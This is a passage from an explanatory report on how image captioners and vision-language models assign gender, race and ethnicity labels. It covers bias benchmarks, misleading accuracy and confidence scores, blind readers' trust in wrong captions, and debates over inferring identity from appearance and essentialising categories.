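They tested it on COCO pictures in which annotators had marked the person's gender as clear or unclear. Gender could be unclear because, for instance, the person faced away from the camera. The figures are the percentage of captions that contained a gendered word. Two prompts told the model not to assign a gender when it was ambiguous, and the table shows the more effective one.

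| Model | Method | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unchanged | 36.22% | 80.27% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Prompt | 16.34% | 54.92% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BioPro | 23.01% | 68.74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Unchanged | 15.87% | 72.55% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Prompt | 7.08% | 38.69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | BioPro | 12.27% | 64.06% |

Lin and colleagues rank the methods by a score that penalises adding gendered words without evidence and removing them despite evidence. BioPro scores best on both models, though on LLaVA-NeXT it improves the score only from 15.87 to 14.92. The score uses percentages within each set of pictures and doesn't account for the sets' sizes, which are 3,410 pictures where gender is unclear and 10,780 where it is clear. Based on the LLaVA-1.5 figures, BioPro would remove gendered words from about 32 unclear and about 88 clear cases in 1,000 pictures with that mix. Whether that is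 worthwhile depends on how much worse an unfounded "man" is than a missing one. The test also checks only whether a gendered word appears, not whether it is correct.

### Example captions in the prompt

With in-context learning, a developer shows a vision-language model a few captioned pictures before the one it has to describe. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, varied the gender of the people in these examples and tested six models. Examples showing only one gender generally made errors about the other more common.

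The effect on captions was small. The largest difference in errors about women was for Phi-3.5-Vision, whose error rate was 2.25% after eight male-only examples and 0.79% after eight female-only ones. In a second task, the model was given a picture of a worker with someone else, such as a doctor with a patient, and had to continue a phrase like "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". On this task, Qwen-VL's error rate for women was 85.5% after male-only examples and 9.7% after female-only ones.

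Part of this contrast probably comes from the scoring. A caption that said "person" counted as correct, whereas the pronoun test compared only "his" with "her" and had no neutral option. Still, a model that looks nearly unbiased in captions can be badly biased when a sentence requires a pronoun. Developers wouldn't have seen this from standard caption quality scores, which barely changed as the errors shifted.

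Choosing examples that resembled the new picture didn't help either, because the pool contained twice as many men as women. Xiang and colleagues had more success replacing the example photographs with synthetic images made from the same captions. This narrowed the gap between errors about men and errors about women in most of the models they tried, but most models also mentioned gender less often.

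Captioners have nonetheless improved a great deal since 2018. Burns and colleagues' ordinary captioner got the gender wrong in 34% of pictures of women. In Xiang and colleagues' test, Phi-3.5-Vision did so in about 2%, even after eight male-only examples. Both tests used pictures from COCO and did not count "person" as an error, but Xiang and colleagues' pictures were easier because each showed only one person, with an unambiguous gender label.

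### How 98% accuracy can hide a group that is always wrong

A low overall error rate may still leave some people with wrong labels almost every time. Suppose a system labels 99% of people with 99% accuracy and is always wrong about the remaining 1%. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9801

or about 98%. In a population of 10,000, it makes 99 mistakes among the 9,900 people it handles well and 100 mistakes among the other 100. Half of all the errors fall on one person in a hundred. If the developers then halved the error rate for the majority, overall accuracy would rise to about 98.5% and the minority would notice no difference.

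A system that is 98% accurate overall gives people in that minority the wrong label every time, rather than in 2% of their photographs.

Overall accuracy also depends on who appears in the test pictures. Burns and colleagues' ordinary captioner had an error rate of 12.83% on a test set with about three men for every woman, and 19.30% on a set with equal numbers. The rate was higher on the second set because a larger share of its pictures showed women, and the captioner got those wrong more often.

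Large services can also produce many wrong labels even at low error rates. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018, according to WIRED. If such a service put a gender label on just one portrait per user, a 2% error rate would mean 10 million wrong labels. A one-in-a-million error would still happen 500 times. Mitchell called such mistakes "the poisoned needle in a haystack", since a single one can do wide social damage. That is true of "gorilla" applied to a Black man, but much less obviously true of "man" applied to a woman, where the number of errors matters more than whether one ever occurs.

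### Why a confidence score is not an accuracy rate

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its labels are right. If a label with a score of 0.98 were wrong only 2% of the time, a developer could choose an acceptable error rate and set the threshold to match. But the model learns which words usually go with which pictures, and its score reflects those patterns even when a new picture doesn't fit them.

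*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) reports errors by Microsoft's captioner of the time. It described an alligator on a golf course as a horse in a lush green field, with 98% confidence, and pasta with pesto and basil as a plate of food with broccoli, with 94% confidence. Of the ten captions in the main experiment, four had scores of 94% or more. If those scores had been accuracy rates, one would expect about 0.1 errors among the four, but there were two. The researchers chose the pictures to include odd cases, so this isn't an estimate of how often the captioner was wrong, but it does show that captions with high scores could still be badly wrong.

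Calibrating a model's scores wouldn't ensure that they are accurate for every group. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a label with a score of 0.95. If the labels are right for 98% of 900 of them and for 68% of the other 100, then 950 are right in total and the model is perfectly calibrated on average. But the score overstates the model's accuracy for the smaller group by 27 percentage points. Facebook's thresholds, or anyone else's, would let all 1,000 labels through.

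### Accuracy by group in recent models

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept pictures, sound and video. The models had to label each face male or female, with no third option. The faces came from two versions of Casual Conversations, a set of videos recorded for fairness testing.

| Model | Women, version 1 | Men, version 1 | Women, version 2 | Men, version 2 |
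|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 94.2% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 96.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 93.3% | 97.5% | 55.0% | 42.5% |

Most of these accuracy figures are high and the gaps between women and men are small, but the results are unstable. With 120 faces in each group, Gemini's five-point gap on version 1 is a difference of six people, and the gap reversed on version 2. Phi-4's accuracy fell from over 93% to roughly chance when the videos changed. A single accuracy figure for a model therefore can't be assumed to hold for all photographs.

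The results for skin tone are worse, and they show how an accuracy score can overstate what a model has learned. Elobaid used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and accepted any answer within one step of the recorded type. On version 2, Qwen answered "3" for 99.8% of the faces, so its accuracy was 100% for types 2, 3 and 4, 0% for types 1, 5 and 6, and 50% overall. Gemini did far better, with an accuracy between 62.5% and 100% for each type.

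Qwen correctly identified the country of origin of 98.8% of the Americans and 13.8% of the Filipinos, largely because it output "USA" so often. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 71.7% for Mexicans to 95.8% for Indians. Even with the best of the four models, nationality labels in captions would be much less reliable than gender labels.

The format of a question can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. Narayan, VS and Patel (2025), in *FaceXBench*, asked one model to pick a person's age range from four options. The model was right 88% of the time when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were close to the right one. A choice between "male" and "female" is also an easy format. Captioning is harder because the person may be small, blurred or facing away, but easier because the software can write "person".

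### Why blind readers rarely catch the error

A sighted person who reads "a horse" under a picture of an alligator will see the mistake and ignore it. To learn how blind readers respond, MacLeod and colleagues sat with six blind Twitter users as they went through 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers told the participants that an algorithm had written the captions and would sometimes be wrong, and many captions included disclaimers.

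The participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they tended to invent a story that connected the two. Hillary Clinton had tweeted a photo of herself walking on stage, with a message about proving wrong the people who say "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman supposed he was an elderly skateboarder. She had said earlier that she always checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but she admitted she would probably have shared this one.

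In another case, The New York Times had tweeted an article about gay people in Italy with a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's statue of David. The caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet and called the person "she". One participant concluded that the picture showed a tennis player and that "maybe she's gay". The caption was entirely wrong, but the participant had trusted its pronoun and believed the picture showed a woman.

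In a follow-up online experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people rated ten captions, at least six of which named something that wasn't in the picture. Their average trust in the captions was 3.9 out of 5. People who heard a disclaimer giving the chance that a caption was wrong ("There's a 2% chance I'm wrong") trusted the mismatched captions less than people who heard the chance that it was right, with averages of 1.8 and 2.0 on a three-point scale. The disclaimer's wording made no difference to trust in captions that fitted their tweets.

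Wrong gender labels are especially hard to notice because they usually fit the rest of the post. If the man at the bus stop posts his picture with the words "Finally, some rain", the caption "a woman in a yellow raincoat" gives a listener no reason to doubt it. Even a friend who knows that he is a man might think the photo shows someone else. One participant in the first study described the general difficulty: "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

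*Misfitting With AI* (2024) notes that most of the tools developers use to explain a model's output assume sight. Heatmaps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result. Burns and colleagues used them to check whether a model based the word "woman" on the person or on the kitchen. A blind reader can't make that check, though a model could in principle report the same thing in words.

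One of the six blind readers, a software developer, was shaken by how wrong some of the captions were, but he still preferred more information that might be wrong to only safe captions. He wanted to decide for himself whether to trust it, but he would need some evidence to do that, and the caption is often all he has.

### Does high accuracy settle the matter?

A defender of gender labels could argue that good models now get gender right about 95% of the time or more, that sighted strangers also misjudge people, and that software as accurate as a stranger should be allowed to use the labels. On error rates alone, the defender has a point. The 34% error rate for women in 2018 was a strong reason to keep "man" and "woman" out of captions, but a 2% rate is a much weaker one.

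However, a high average accuracy is not enough to support the argument. The high figures come mostly from clear pictures of one person. LLaVA-1.5 still used a gendered word in 36% of captions for pictures that annotators couldn't classify, and the accuracy figures exclude these captions because there was no agreed answer to score them against. The remaining errors may also repeatedly affect the same people, such as women with cropped hair. Elobaid's groups are too broad to reveal this, since the figure for "women" is an average over all women.

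The comparison with strangers is also weaker than it looks. A stranger who calls the man at the bus stop "she" may be corrected within seconds, but a wrong caption stays on the page, and the readers who depend on it are the least able to notice the mistake.

Accuracy scores give a wrong "gorilla" label the same weight as a wrong "man" label. A company that wanted to base its policy on accuracy would have to count these errors separately, test on the kinds of pictures its users post, and publish error rates for groups much narrower than "women" and "men".

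## What a photograph can show about gender, race and ethnicity

A category may have no fixed definition, and a photograph may not show who belongs to it. Hanley and colleagues distinguish these two problems. Either can undermine a count of wrong labels, which assumes that there is a right one.

A photograph may lack the information needed to tell whether a word applies, or the word itself may be vague, and either problem can occur without the other. A person's age in years has an exact definition, but a photograph doesn't reveal it. People can disagree about whether a man is bald even when a clear photograph shows every hair he has left.

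### Five hard cases

**Age.** In many countries a boy of 17 is legally a child, but a photograph of him in a business suit cannot show this. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, a study of racial labels in face datasets, mention in passing that a person can look much younger than they are. In everyday speech, "child" also has no sharp boundary, so people who knew the boy's exact age might still disagree about whether to call him one. Scheuerman and colleagues found that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, scored one picture of a young woman highly for both "child" (0.986) and "adult" (0.893).

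**Gender.** Some Indigenous people in North America use the term "two-spirit" for roles outside the categories of man and woman. A captioner that has only those two words cannot label a two-spirit person's gender correctly. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023), a paper on gender in information-access research, attributes the two-gender scheme to centuries of European colonisation and argues that colonisation erased other genders in Indigenous and non-Western societies. This account may oversimplify the history, but gender categories do differ between societies. Adding "two-spirit" to the captioner's vocabulary would make the correct label available, but few photographs would show that it applied.

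If a girl has one Black parent and one white parent, people who know her whole family may still disagree about whether she is Black, white or multiracial, and a portrait of her doesn't show her family. Ancestry is also a less objective test of race than it seems. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, point out that there is no biological standard for an ancestor's race, so a family tree only records the labels that earlier people used.

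**Ethnicity.** A Black woman from the Dominican Republic might call herself Dominican, Latina, Afro-Latina or Black, and her friends might disagree about which of these is her ethnicity and which is her race. Strangers who see her photograph may see her only as Black, or wrongly as African American. *Participatory Approaches to Addressing Missing COVID-19 Race and Ethnicity Data* lists Afro-Latinos, Native Americans and Arabs among the groups that others often misclassify.

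A photograph of a man lighting a menorah doesn't show whether he is a believer, an atheist from a Jewish family or a neighbour who came to dinner. Even someone who knew all about the atheist would have to decide whether "Jewish" refers to belief or descent.

Asking the person in a photograph can supply a fact that the picture leaves out, such as a date of birth or a religious belief, but it can't settle a disagreement about what a word means. What the photograph can show also depends on which definition the reader has in mind.

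### The argument that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance"

Google's statement about dropping "man" and "woman" from its tags, in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, does not explain why appearance is not enough. A plausible reconstruction of the argument has three premises:

1. Gender is a matter of identity, so whether someone is a woman depends on how she identifies.
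2. Identity is not visible.
3. A system should not assert what it cannot see.

If all three are true, software should not print "man" or "woman" on the basis of a photograph.

Critics of gender-recognition software widely accept the first premise. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), for example, calls gender "a matter of self-identification and determination". Scheuerman and colleagues are more cautious. They list several accounts of gender, including a person's own sense of it, how they present themselves and the category society imposes on them. They object that commercial software reduces all of these to "presentation equals gender".

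They also tested how well presentation predicts self-identified gender. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to label their own gender. Every picture was clear and showed one largely visible face. The researchers ran the pictures through four commercial classifiers, treating the hashtag as the correct answer. The table gives the percentage each service got right.

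| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

VentureBeat reported that such software misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time. That figure matches Amazon's result, which was the worst of the four; the average was about 30%. People who use these hashtags may look different from trans people in general, so the exact rates might not hold elsewhere.

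The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. The classifiers could return only two genders, so Scheuerman and colleagues set the accuracy for these hashtags at 0% without counting. The accuracy would be the same whatever the people looked like.

### Appearance predicts gender for most people

The results for #woman and #man conflict with Google's wording. The classifiers inferred gender from appearance, in the ordinary sense of "infer", and were correct in about 98% of cases.

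This weakens the argument that captions should not assert what is not visible, though gender may still be a matter of identity, since a reliable sign of something need not be the thing itself. A rule against asserting anything unseen would forbid most captions that are useful. For example, a captioner that writes "a couple drinking coffee" has not established that the two people are together or that the cups contain coffee.

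A defender of Google could propose a narrower rule, that software should not present a guess about a person as fact when a mistake would wrong them. That would permit "coffee" and might still exclude "woman". But the policy would then depend on how often the guess is wrong and how much harm a mistake does, two factors that Google's word "cannot" seemed to make irrelevant.

The defender can also reply that the mistakes repeatedly affect people who don't follow the usual conventions about hair, clothes and make-up. Race affects the errors too. *Fairness through Feedback* cites a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which commercial gender classifiers had error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men.

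Training on self-identified gender could reduce such errors, and Scheuerman and colleagues recommend it where a system really needs information about gender. But they also warn against training software to recognise trans people, because others could use such software to harm them.

People sometimes display their identity in writing, which is an exception to the premise that identity is not visible. One agender person in the Instagram collection wore a T-shirt reading "not cis", meaning their gender differs from the one assigned at birth. Three services classified this person as male, and Amazon's classified them as female. The classifiers analysed only the face, but a current vision-language model could read the shirt. For a picture like this, the writing would make "person" a better caption than "man".

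### The label may describe only apparent gender

Another objection is that the word "woman" in a caption may describe only the gender a person appears to be, not their identity, as Amazon's gender predictions do. AWS's documentation page *public class Gender* gives the example of a male actor who wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role. The service might predict "female", which could be correct as a description of his appearance.

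If the label means apparent gender, the argument's first premise is false, because apparent gender is visible and the software labels only what the image shows.

Readers don't see the documentation, so someone who hears "a woman in a yellow raincoat" will normally take it as a statement about the person rather than their appearance. The same misunderstanding can arise when one program passes labels to another. Scheuerman and colleagues give an example of IBM's output for a picture representing an #agender post. A field named "gender" contains the value "FEMALE" and a score of 0.9998667, with nothing to indicate to a programmer that the score concerns appearance. Clarifai was clearer because it called its category "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". A caption could similarly say "a feminine-looking person", but many readers would find the phrase odd or take it as a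 hint that the person is not a woman.

Apparent gender also depends on who is looking. A developer could define it as the gender that most people in a chosen group would perceive, and test captions against that standard. The developer would still have to choose the group and decide how to word the caption when the group's members disagree.

Museums have tried intermediate rules. Hanley and colleagues report that the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York lets its writers describe gender when it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", so a clear presentation can be enough. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago requires gender to be both evident and verifiable, which means a writer would need a source besides the picture.

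Others reject the premise about identity because they think the words "man" and "woman" refer to sex. In *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex not gender identity*, The College Fix, a conservative American campus news site, interprets Scheuerman and colleagues' experiment as evidence that the software detects sex. The results don't fit that reading well. A classifier that detected sex assigned at birth would have labelled most of the trans women "male", but these classifiers labelled 87% of them "female". Hormone treatment may have changed some of the women's faces, and others may have relied on hair and make-up, but in either case the classifiers labelled them by how they looked in the photograph.

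The apparent-gender objection is therefore the stronger of the two. A photograph cannot show a person's gender identity. This is a good reason not to present "woman" as a fact about that identity, but it does not rule out a caption that makes clear it is describing an impression.

### Whether observers agree about race

Companies had already treated race more cautiously than gender. Scheuerman and colleagues found that in 2019 the large American services left race and ethnicity out of their facial analysis, while Amazon and IBM still predicted gender.

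The argument about identity does not fully apply to race. Few people think that claiming a race is enough to belong to it, since ancestry and treatment by others also matter. Khan and Fu cite an argument that researchers can't ignore racial categories because how others perceive a person's race affects that person's life. Perceived race may therefore be worth reporting even when it differs from the race a person claims. But a caption can report it as a single word only if observers broadly agree on it.

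Khan and Fu studied four collections of face photographs that researchers use to check software for bias. All four use versions of the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each collection, so that it learned how that collection's labellers had applied the categories, and then compared the labels the classifiers gave to the same faces. Each classifier did worse on the other collections than on new faces from its own. The largest drop was from 90% to 72%.

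To test whether unfamiliar kinds of faces in the other collections could explain this, Khan and Fu split each collection into three and trained a classifier on each part. On average, classifiers from the same collection agreed with one another more than classifiers from different collections did, although each had only a third as much training data. The people who labelled the collections had apparently used different rules for the same category names.

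Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If pairs of classifiers agreed 80% of the time and would have agreed 25% by chance, κ would be about 0.73. The average κ was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White.

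Khan and Fu suspected that the collections contained only a narrow range of Black faces, which could make it seem that a photograph shows whether someone is Black more clearly than whether someone is white. They gathered new photographs of two ethnic groups from each of four regions and measured how much the classifiers agreed on them.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
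| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact scores are uncertain, but there is a large gap in every region. The classifiers agreed about people who fit a common image of each race and disagreed about many others. Khan and Fu found the photographs through ethnic festivals, location data and lists of public figures, so they did not try to read ethnicity from faces either.

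The classifiers also disagreed more about some people than others. In the two collections with several photographs of each person, some people got almost the same label from every classifier in every picture, while others repeatedly got conflicting labels. A better photograph of someone in the second group would probably not resolve the disagreement.

### Human observers and multiracial faces

Human observers have similar difficulties. Herman (2010), in *Do You See What I Am*, found that observers perceived close to half of multiracial adolescents as belonging to a single race. Ma and colleagues report that as few as 20% of raters may recognise a biracial face as biracial, and that researchers would consider a rate of 60% fairly high.

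When people misjudge someone's race or ethnicity from their face, they can name a group the person has no connection to. In research that Ma and colleagues review, people who could answer in their own words often described the faces of people with Black and white ancestry as Hispanic or Middle Eastern. *How Do Multiracial and Monoracial People Categorize Multiracial Faces* found that Asian, white and multiracial observers all tended to call Asian–white faces Asian, white or Hispanic.

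Herman found that observers' own race made no difference to how often their labels matched the adolescents' self-identification. Vahaba (2023), in *How people perceive multiracial faces isn't always so Black and White*, reports on research in which Black and white people categorised racially ambiguous faces differently. Both findings can be true, because two groups can make different mistakes equally often.

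*Estimating Genetic Ancestry Proportions from Faces* found that White observers overestimated the Native American ancestry of people in photographs by an average of 5.6 percentage points compared with genetic tests, while Native American observers underestimated it by an average of 1.7 points. The two groups formed different impressions of the same faces, but these averages don't show how accurate a typical guess was, because high and low guesses partly cancel out.

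For some groups, though, observers are nearly always right. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites an American health survey in which observed race matched self-identified race for 98% of white and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* reports that observers had recorded 97.6% of self-reported white patients as white in medical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but had also recorded 58.2% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients as white. Those observers probably had more information than a photograph provides.

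In the United States, observers can usually tell how people who identify as white or Black would describe their race, so the claim that race cannot be inferred from appearance is too sweeping. Observers do much worse with people from smaller groups or with mixed ancestry, and a captioning system cannot identify these cases in advance.

### The same photograph in Brazil and the United States

The observers in these American studies shared a country, but Chen, de Paula Couto and colleagues (2017), in *To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)*, compared Americans with Brazilians in three experiments. The University of Utah describes the work in *Black, white or multicultural* (2017).

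In the first experiment, participants saw pictures of multiracial children and read that a child's parents were both Black, both white, or one Black and one white. When asked for the child's race, Americans mostly went by the parents' race, while Brazilians were more likely to go by the child's looks.

The second experiment used portraits that varied in skin tone and facial features. Brazilians relied most strongly on skin tone, whereas Americans used both. Even people who judge race by appearance may therefore use different visual cues.

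In the third, participants read about either social advantages for white people or a social change that favoured Black people, and then categorised a series of portraits. Americans who were more supportive of social hierarchies saw more of the people as Black when what they had read made them feel that the existing order was under threat. Brazilians with similar attitudes did not.

The first experiment suggests that whether a photograph can show race depends on how race is defined. A portrait contains most of what an observer needs if race depends on looks, as it usually does in Brazil, but it leaves out the deciding fact if race depends on parentage, as it usually does in the United States.

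However, visible traits do not always place a person in a clear racial category. *Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race* (2014) notes that Latin American countries have generally lacked institutional systems of racial classification, so the boundaries are blurred and people can move between categories. Observers may also judge race by more than looks. Khan and Fu cite research in which observers took education into account when judging race, and a photograph may hint at a person's education through their clothes or surroundings.

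Suppose a man in Salvador, in north-eastern Brazil, posts a portrait of himself, and a blind woman in Chicago asks for a description. His neighbours might call him white or mixed, while sighted people in Chicago might call him Black. From the caption "a Black man", she would learn how people around her would see him, but it might be a description that neither he nor anyone he knows would use. Making the software more accurate wouldn't settle which label to use, because each is correct by the standards of one of the two places.

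### The language of the caption

The language of a prompt can also affect how software associates people with words. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The study used the same face photographs with prompts in ten languages, including prompts about criminals and about trustworthy or powerful people.

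For each prompt, the researchers compared the average match scores of different groups. A "skew" of 0.25 means that one group's score was 25% higher than the other's. With one model, the skew between men and women on the crime prompts was 0.87 in English, 0.12 in Spanish and 1.27 in Turkish. The faces were the same in all three languages, so the differences came from the text and how the model processed it. Translation may explain some of the differences, because another AI model translated the prompts and the researchers had only a few of them checked.

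Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that languages with strong grammatical gender, such as Spanish, make these biases worse. But the figures above for Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, suggest the opposite. The study gives stronger evidence that language affects bias than it does about which languages cause the most. It also measured associations with stereotypes, so it doesn't show that a captioner would call someone "a woman" in one language and "a man" in another.

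Grammar can affect whether a caption gives someone's gender. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so a caption can refer back to someone without giving their gender. In Spanish, many words for people have masculine and feminine forms, so software that translates the English caption "a doctor" has to choose between "un médico" and "una médica". A company could remove every gendered word from its English captions and still add gender when it translates them into Spanish.

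## Essentialising: how an accurate label can still misrepresent

Suppose a trans woman posts a photograph of herself on a balcony, and software captions it "a woman watering plants". The label matches her identity and her appearance, and she likes the caption. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) still criticises software in cases like this because it relies on a shallow idea of gender to reach the right word. Critics often call this fault essentialising.

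### What essentialism is

Philosophers use "essence" for whatever makes something the kind of thing it is. A ring is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, and this also explains its colour and weight. Psychologists study people's belief that a category has an essence, whether or not it does. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) defines essentialism as the intuitive belief that certain categories, such as "tiger", "boy" and "gold", have an underlying reality beyond surface appearances. Someone who essentialises boys thinks they share a fixed inner nature that explains how they behave.

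People don't essentialise every group. *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015), a survey article in the journal Philosophy Compass, notes that someone who receives a windfall can join the rich without anyone thinking their intrinsic nature has changed. Cultures differ much more in which social groups they essentialise than in which kinds of animals they do. The article concludes that essentialism about race, religion and nationality is socially transmitted, not innate. What people hear about groups therefore matters, and that could include captions.

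A caption that called the woman on the balcony a man would misclassify her, but that mistake wouldn't require any belief about inner natures. A reader who expected her to be bad at maths would be stereotyping her, though they might blame her schooling rather than her nature. Software that labelled her "woman" because of her long hair would be reifying. An essentialist may think that a woman is a woman because of something inside her, even if her head is shaved.

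### From a caption to a prejudice

The worry about essentialising captions is partly a worry about their effects on readers. It depends on four steps:

1. A caption presents a social category as something visible in the picture.
2. Readers take a noun for a category to mark a deep kind.
3. Repeated labels strengthen that belief.
4. The belief supports prejudice.

Captions could plausibly lead readers to think that gender is a visible property. "A woman in a yellow raincoat" presents the gender, which the software inferred, in the same way as the colour, which the camera recorded. Katzman and colleagues think tagging systems are especially likely to reify groups because they work from visual characteristics and choose from a fixed set of tags. A friend who writes "a woman" may know the person, but readers who know that the software had only the picture may conclude that gender must be visible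 in it. However, readers also allow for inference in descriptions. Few people who hear "a couple drinking coffee", for example, conclude that being a couple is a visible property.

Experiments, mostly with children, support the second step. Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 five- and seven-year-olds about imaginary people such as Rose, who "eats a lot of carrots". Half the children heard each person described with a noun ("She is a carrot-eater"), and half with a verb phrase for the same habit. Those who heard the noun thought the habit was more stable over time and in different circumstances. *Constraints on Social Categorization* (2016), a paper on how children learn about groups, adds that nouns also supported stronger inferences than adjectives did. These findings bear more on gender than on race, because English captions usually make gender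 a noun and race an adjective, as in "a Black man".

The carrot-eater finding is limited evidence about captions, however. A child who hears "carrot-eater" for the first time learns that someone thought the category worth naming, but an adult who hears "woman" already has the category and a lifetime of beliefs about it. A captioner that avoids "woman" also usually prints "person", which is another noun, so the choice is between a narrow category and a broad one.

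Nautilus' *How Our Words Affect Our Thoughts on Race and Gender* describes an experiment closer to a captioned photograph. Four-year-olds saw a photo of someone who was good at a new game called zaggit, then saw photos of men and women of different races and said who else was good at it. Without a label, the children did not tend to favour people of the same race or gender as the player. When the experimenter added "This one is a Wayshian", they did, although the word named neither a race nor a gender. In a follow-up with cartoon characters, noun labels had a similar effect even when the groups had no visible features in common.

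Psychologists disagree about why labels affect children. One theory holds that a label marks a category from early childhood. Another holds that a label begins as one more feature of a thing, like its colour, and may become a category marker later. *Carrot Eaters or Moving Heads* tests these theories against each other. The dispute matters less for captions, because under both theories adult readers can treat a noun as the sign of a category.

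### Does repeated labelling strengthen the belief?

The third step is the weakest. *What a Loaded Generalization* discusses the best-known experiment on how language transmits essentialism, by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012). Four-year-olds and adults saw pictures of Zarpies, an invented social group that matched no familiar one. Some participants heard generic statements, which are about a group as a whole, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others heard statements about individual members, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The children and adults who heard generic statements formed more essentialist beliefs about Zarpies. Later experiments found the same effect in children up to the age of nine, and it lasted at least several days.

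Both groups of participants heard the noun "Zarpie", so the noun can't explain the difference between them. A caption such as "a woman watering plants" describes one woman, so it resembles the sentences about a single Zarpie. The experiment is therefore good evidence against printing "women like plants", but it gives little reason to worry about "a woman watering plants", however often software prints it.

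Vision-language models could pose a greater risk of essentialising than captioners. If a user asks why the model labelled the person on the balcony a woman, it might reply that women have softer jaws or narrower shoulders. That reply generalises about women and presents a visible trait as proof of gender.

In all these experiments, people supplied the labels. No one appears to have tested whether captions written by software make readers more essentialist. A direct test would give two groups of blind readers captions for the same photographs over several weeks, using "woman" and "man" for one group and "person" for the other, and then measure both groups' beliefs about gender.

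Experimenters have found that generic statements about invented groups affect how children judge and treat members of those groups. But believing that a group has a fixed nature doesn't always increase hostility towards it. Campaigners for gay rights have often argued that people are born gay, expecting this to win acceptance. The effect probably depends on the group and on what people think its nature is.

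Together, the four steps describe a possible harm, but the evidence gives little reason to think that a single caption adds much to it. Some critics object for a different reason that doesn't depend on what readers come to believe.

### Keyes on gender recognition

Keyes studied automatic gender recognition, software built to identify people's gender from photographs or videos. Keyes examined the assumptions about gender in 58 research papers published between 1995 and 2017, drawn from seven leading publications and conferences.

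| Assumption | Papers mainly about gender | Other papers | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender has only two categories | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Nobody can change gender | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gender shows in the body | 82.1% | 40.0% | 60.3% |

Keyes counted implicit assumptions as well as explicit ones, so some of these figures depend on interpretation. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture their software had tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes inferred that the researchers thought gender could not change, because they did not consider that the person might be trans. The remark could also have been a careless joke. The figure for two categories is more reliable, because Keyes usually only had to look at the labels.

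Keyes also uses "essentialise" more broadly than Gelman does, to mean treating anything as part of what gender is or should be. Keyes applies the term to one paper's reasoning that a person with a goatee is more likely to be male and less likely to wear lipstick. Wearing lipstick is only a matter of appearance, whereas essentialists in Gelman's sense believe in an underlying nature, so this report would call the paper's reasoning reifying.

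The main argument in *The Misgendering Machines* would apply even to software that made no mistakes. Keyes accepts that some researchers have built systems that include trans people, but thinks these systems still treat gender as something that others assign. Keyes argues that the lives of trans people show that self-knowledge comes first, so a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms".

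This explains what could be wrong with the caption on the balcony photograph. A separate objection concerns who has the authority to decide on a label. If a clerk looked at you and filled in your religion on a form, you might object even if the entry was correct, because the clerk should have asked. That objection would hold even if nobody believed in inner natures.

The complaint is also stronger for some uses than others. Keyes discusses software that controls access to a women's toilet or chooses which advertisement to show a passer-by. A system at a door can exclude someone because of how it classifies them. A caption describes how a person looks, and if the reader takes it as an impression, it doesn't determine the person's gender.

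### What trans interviewees said

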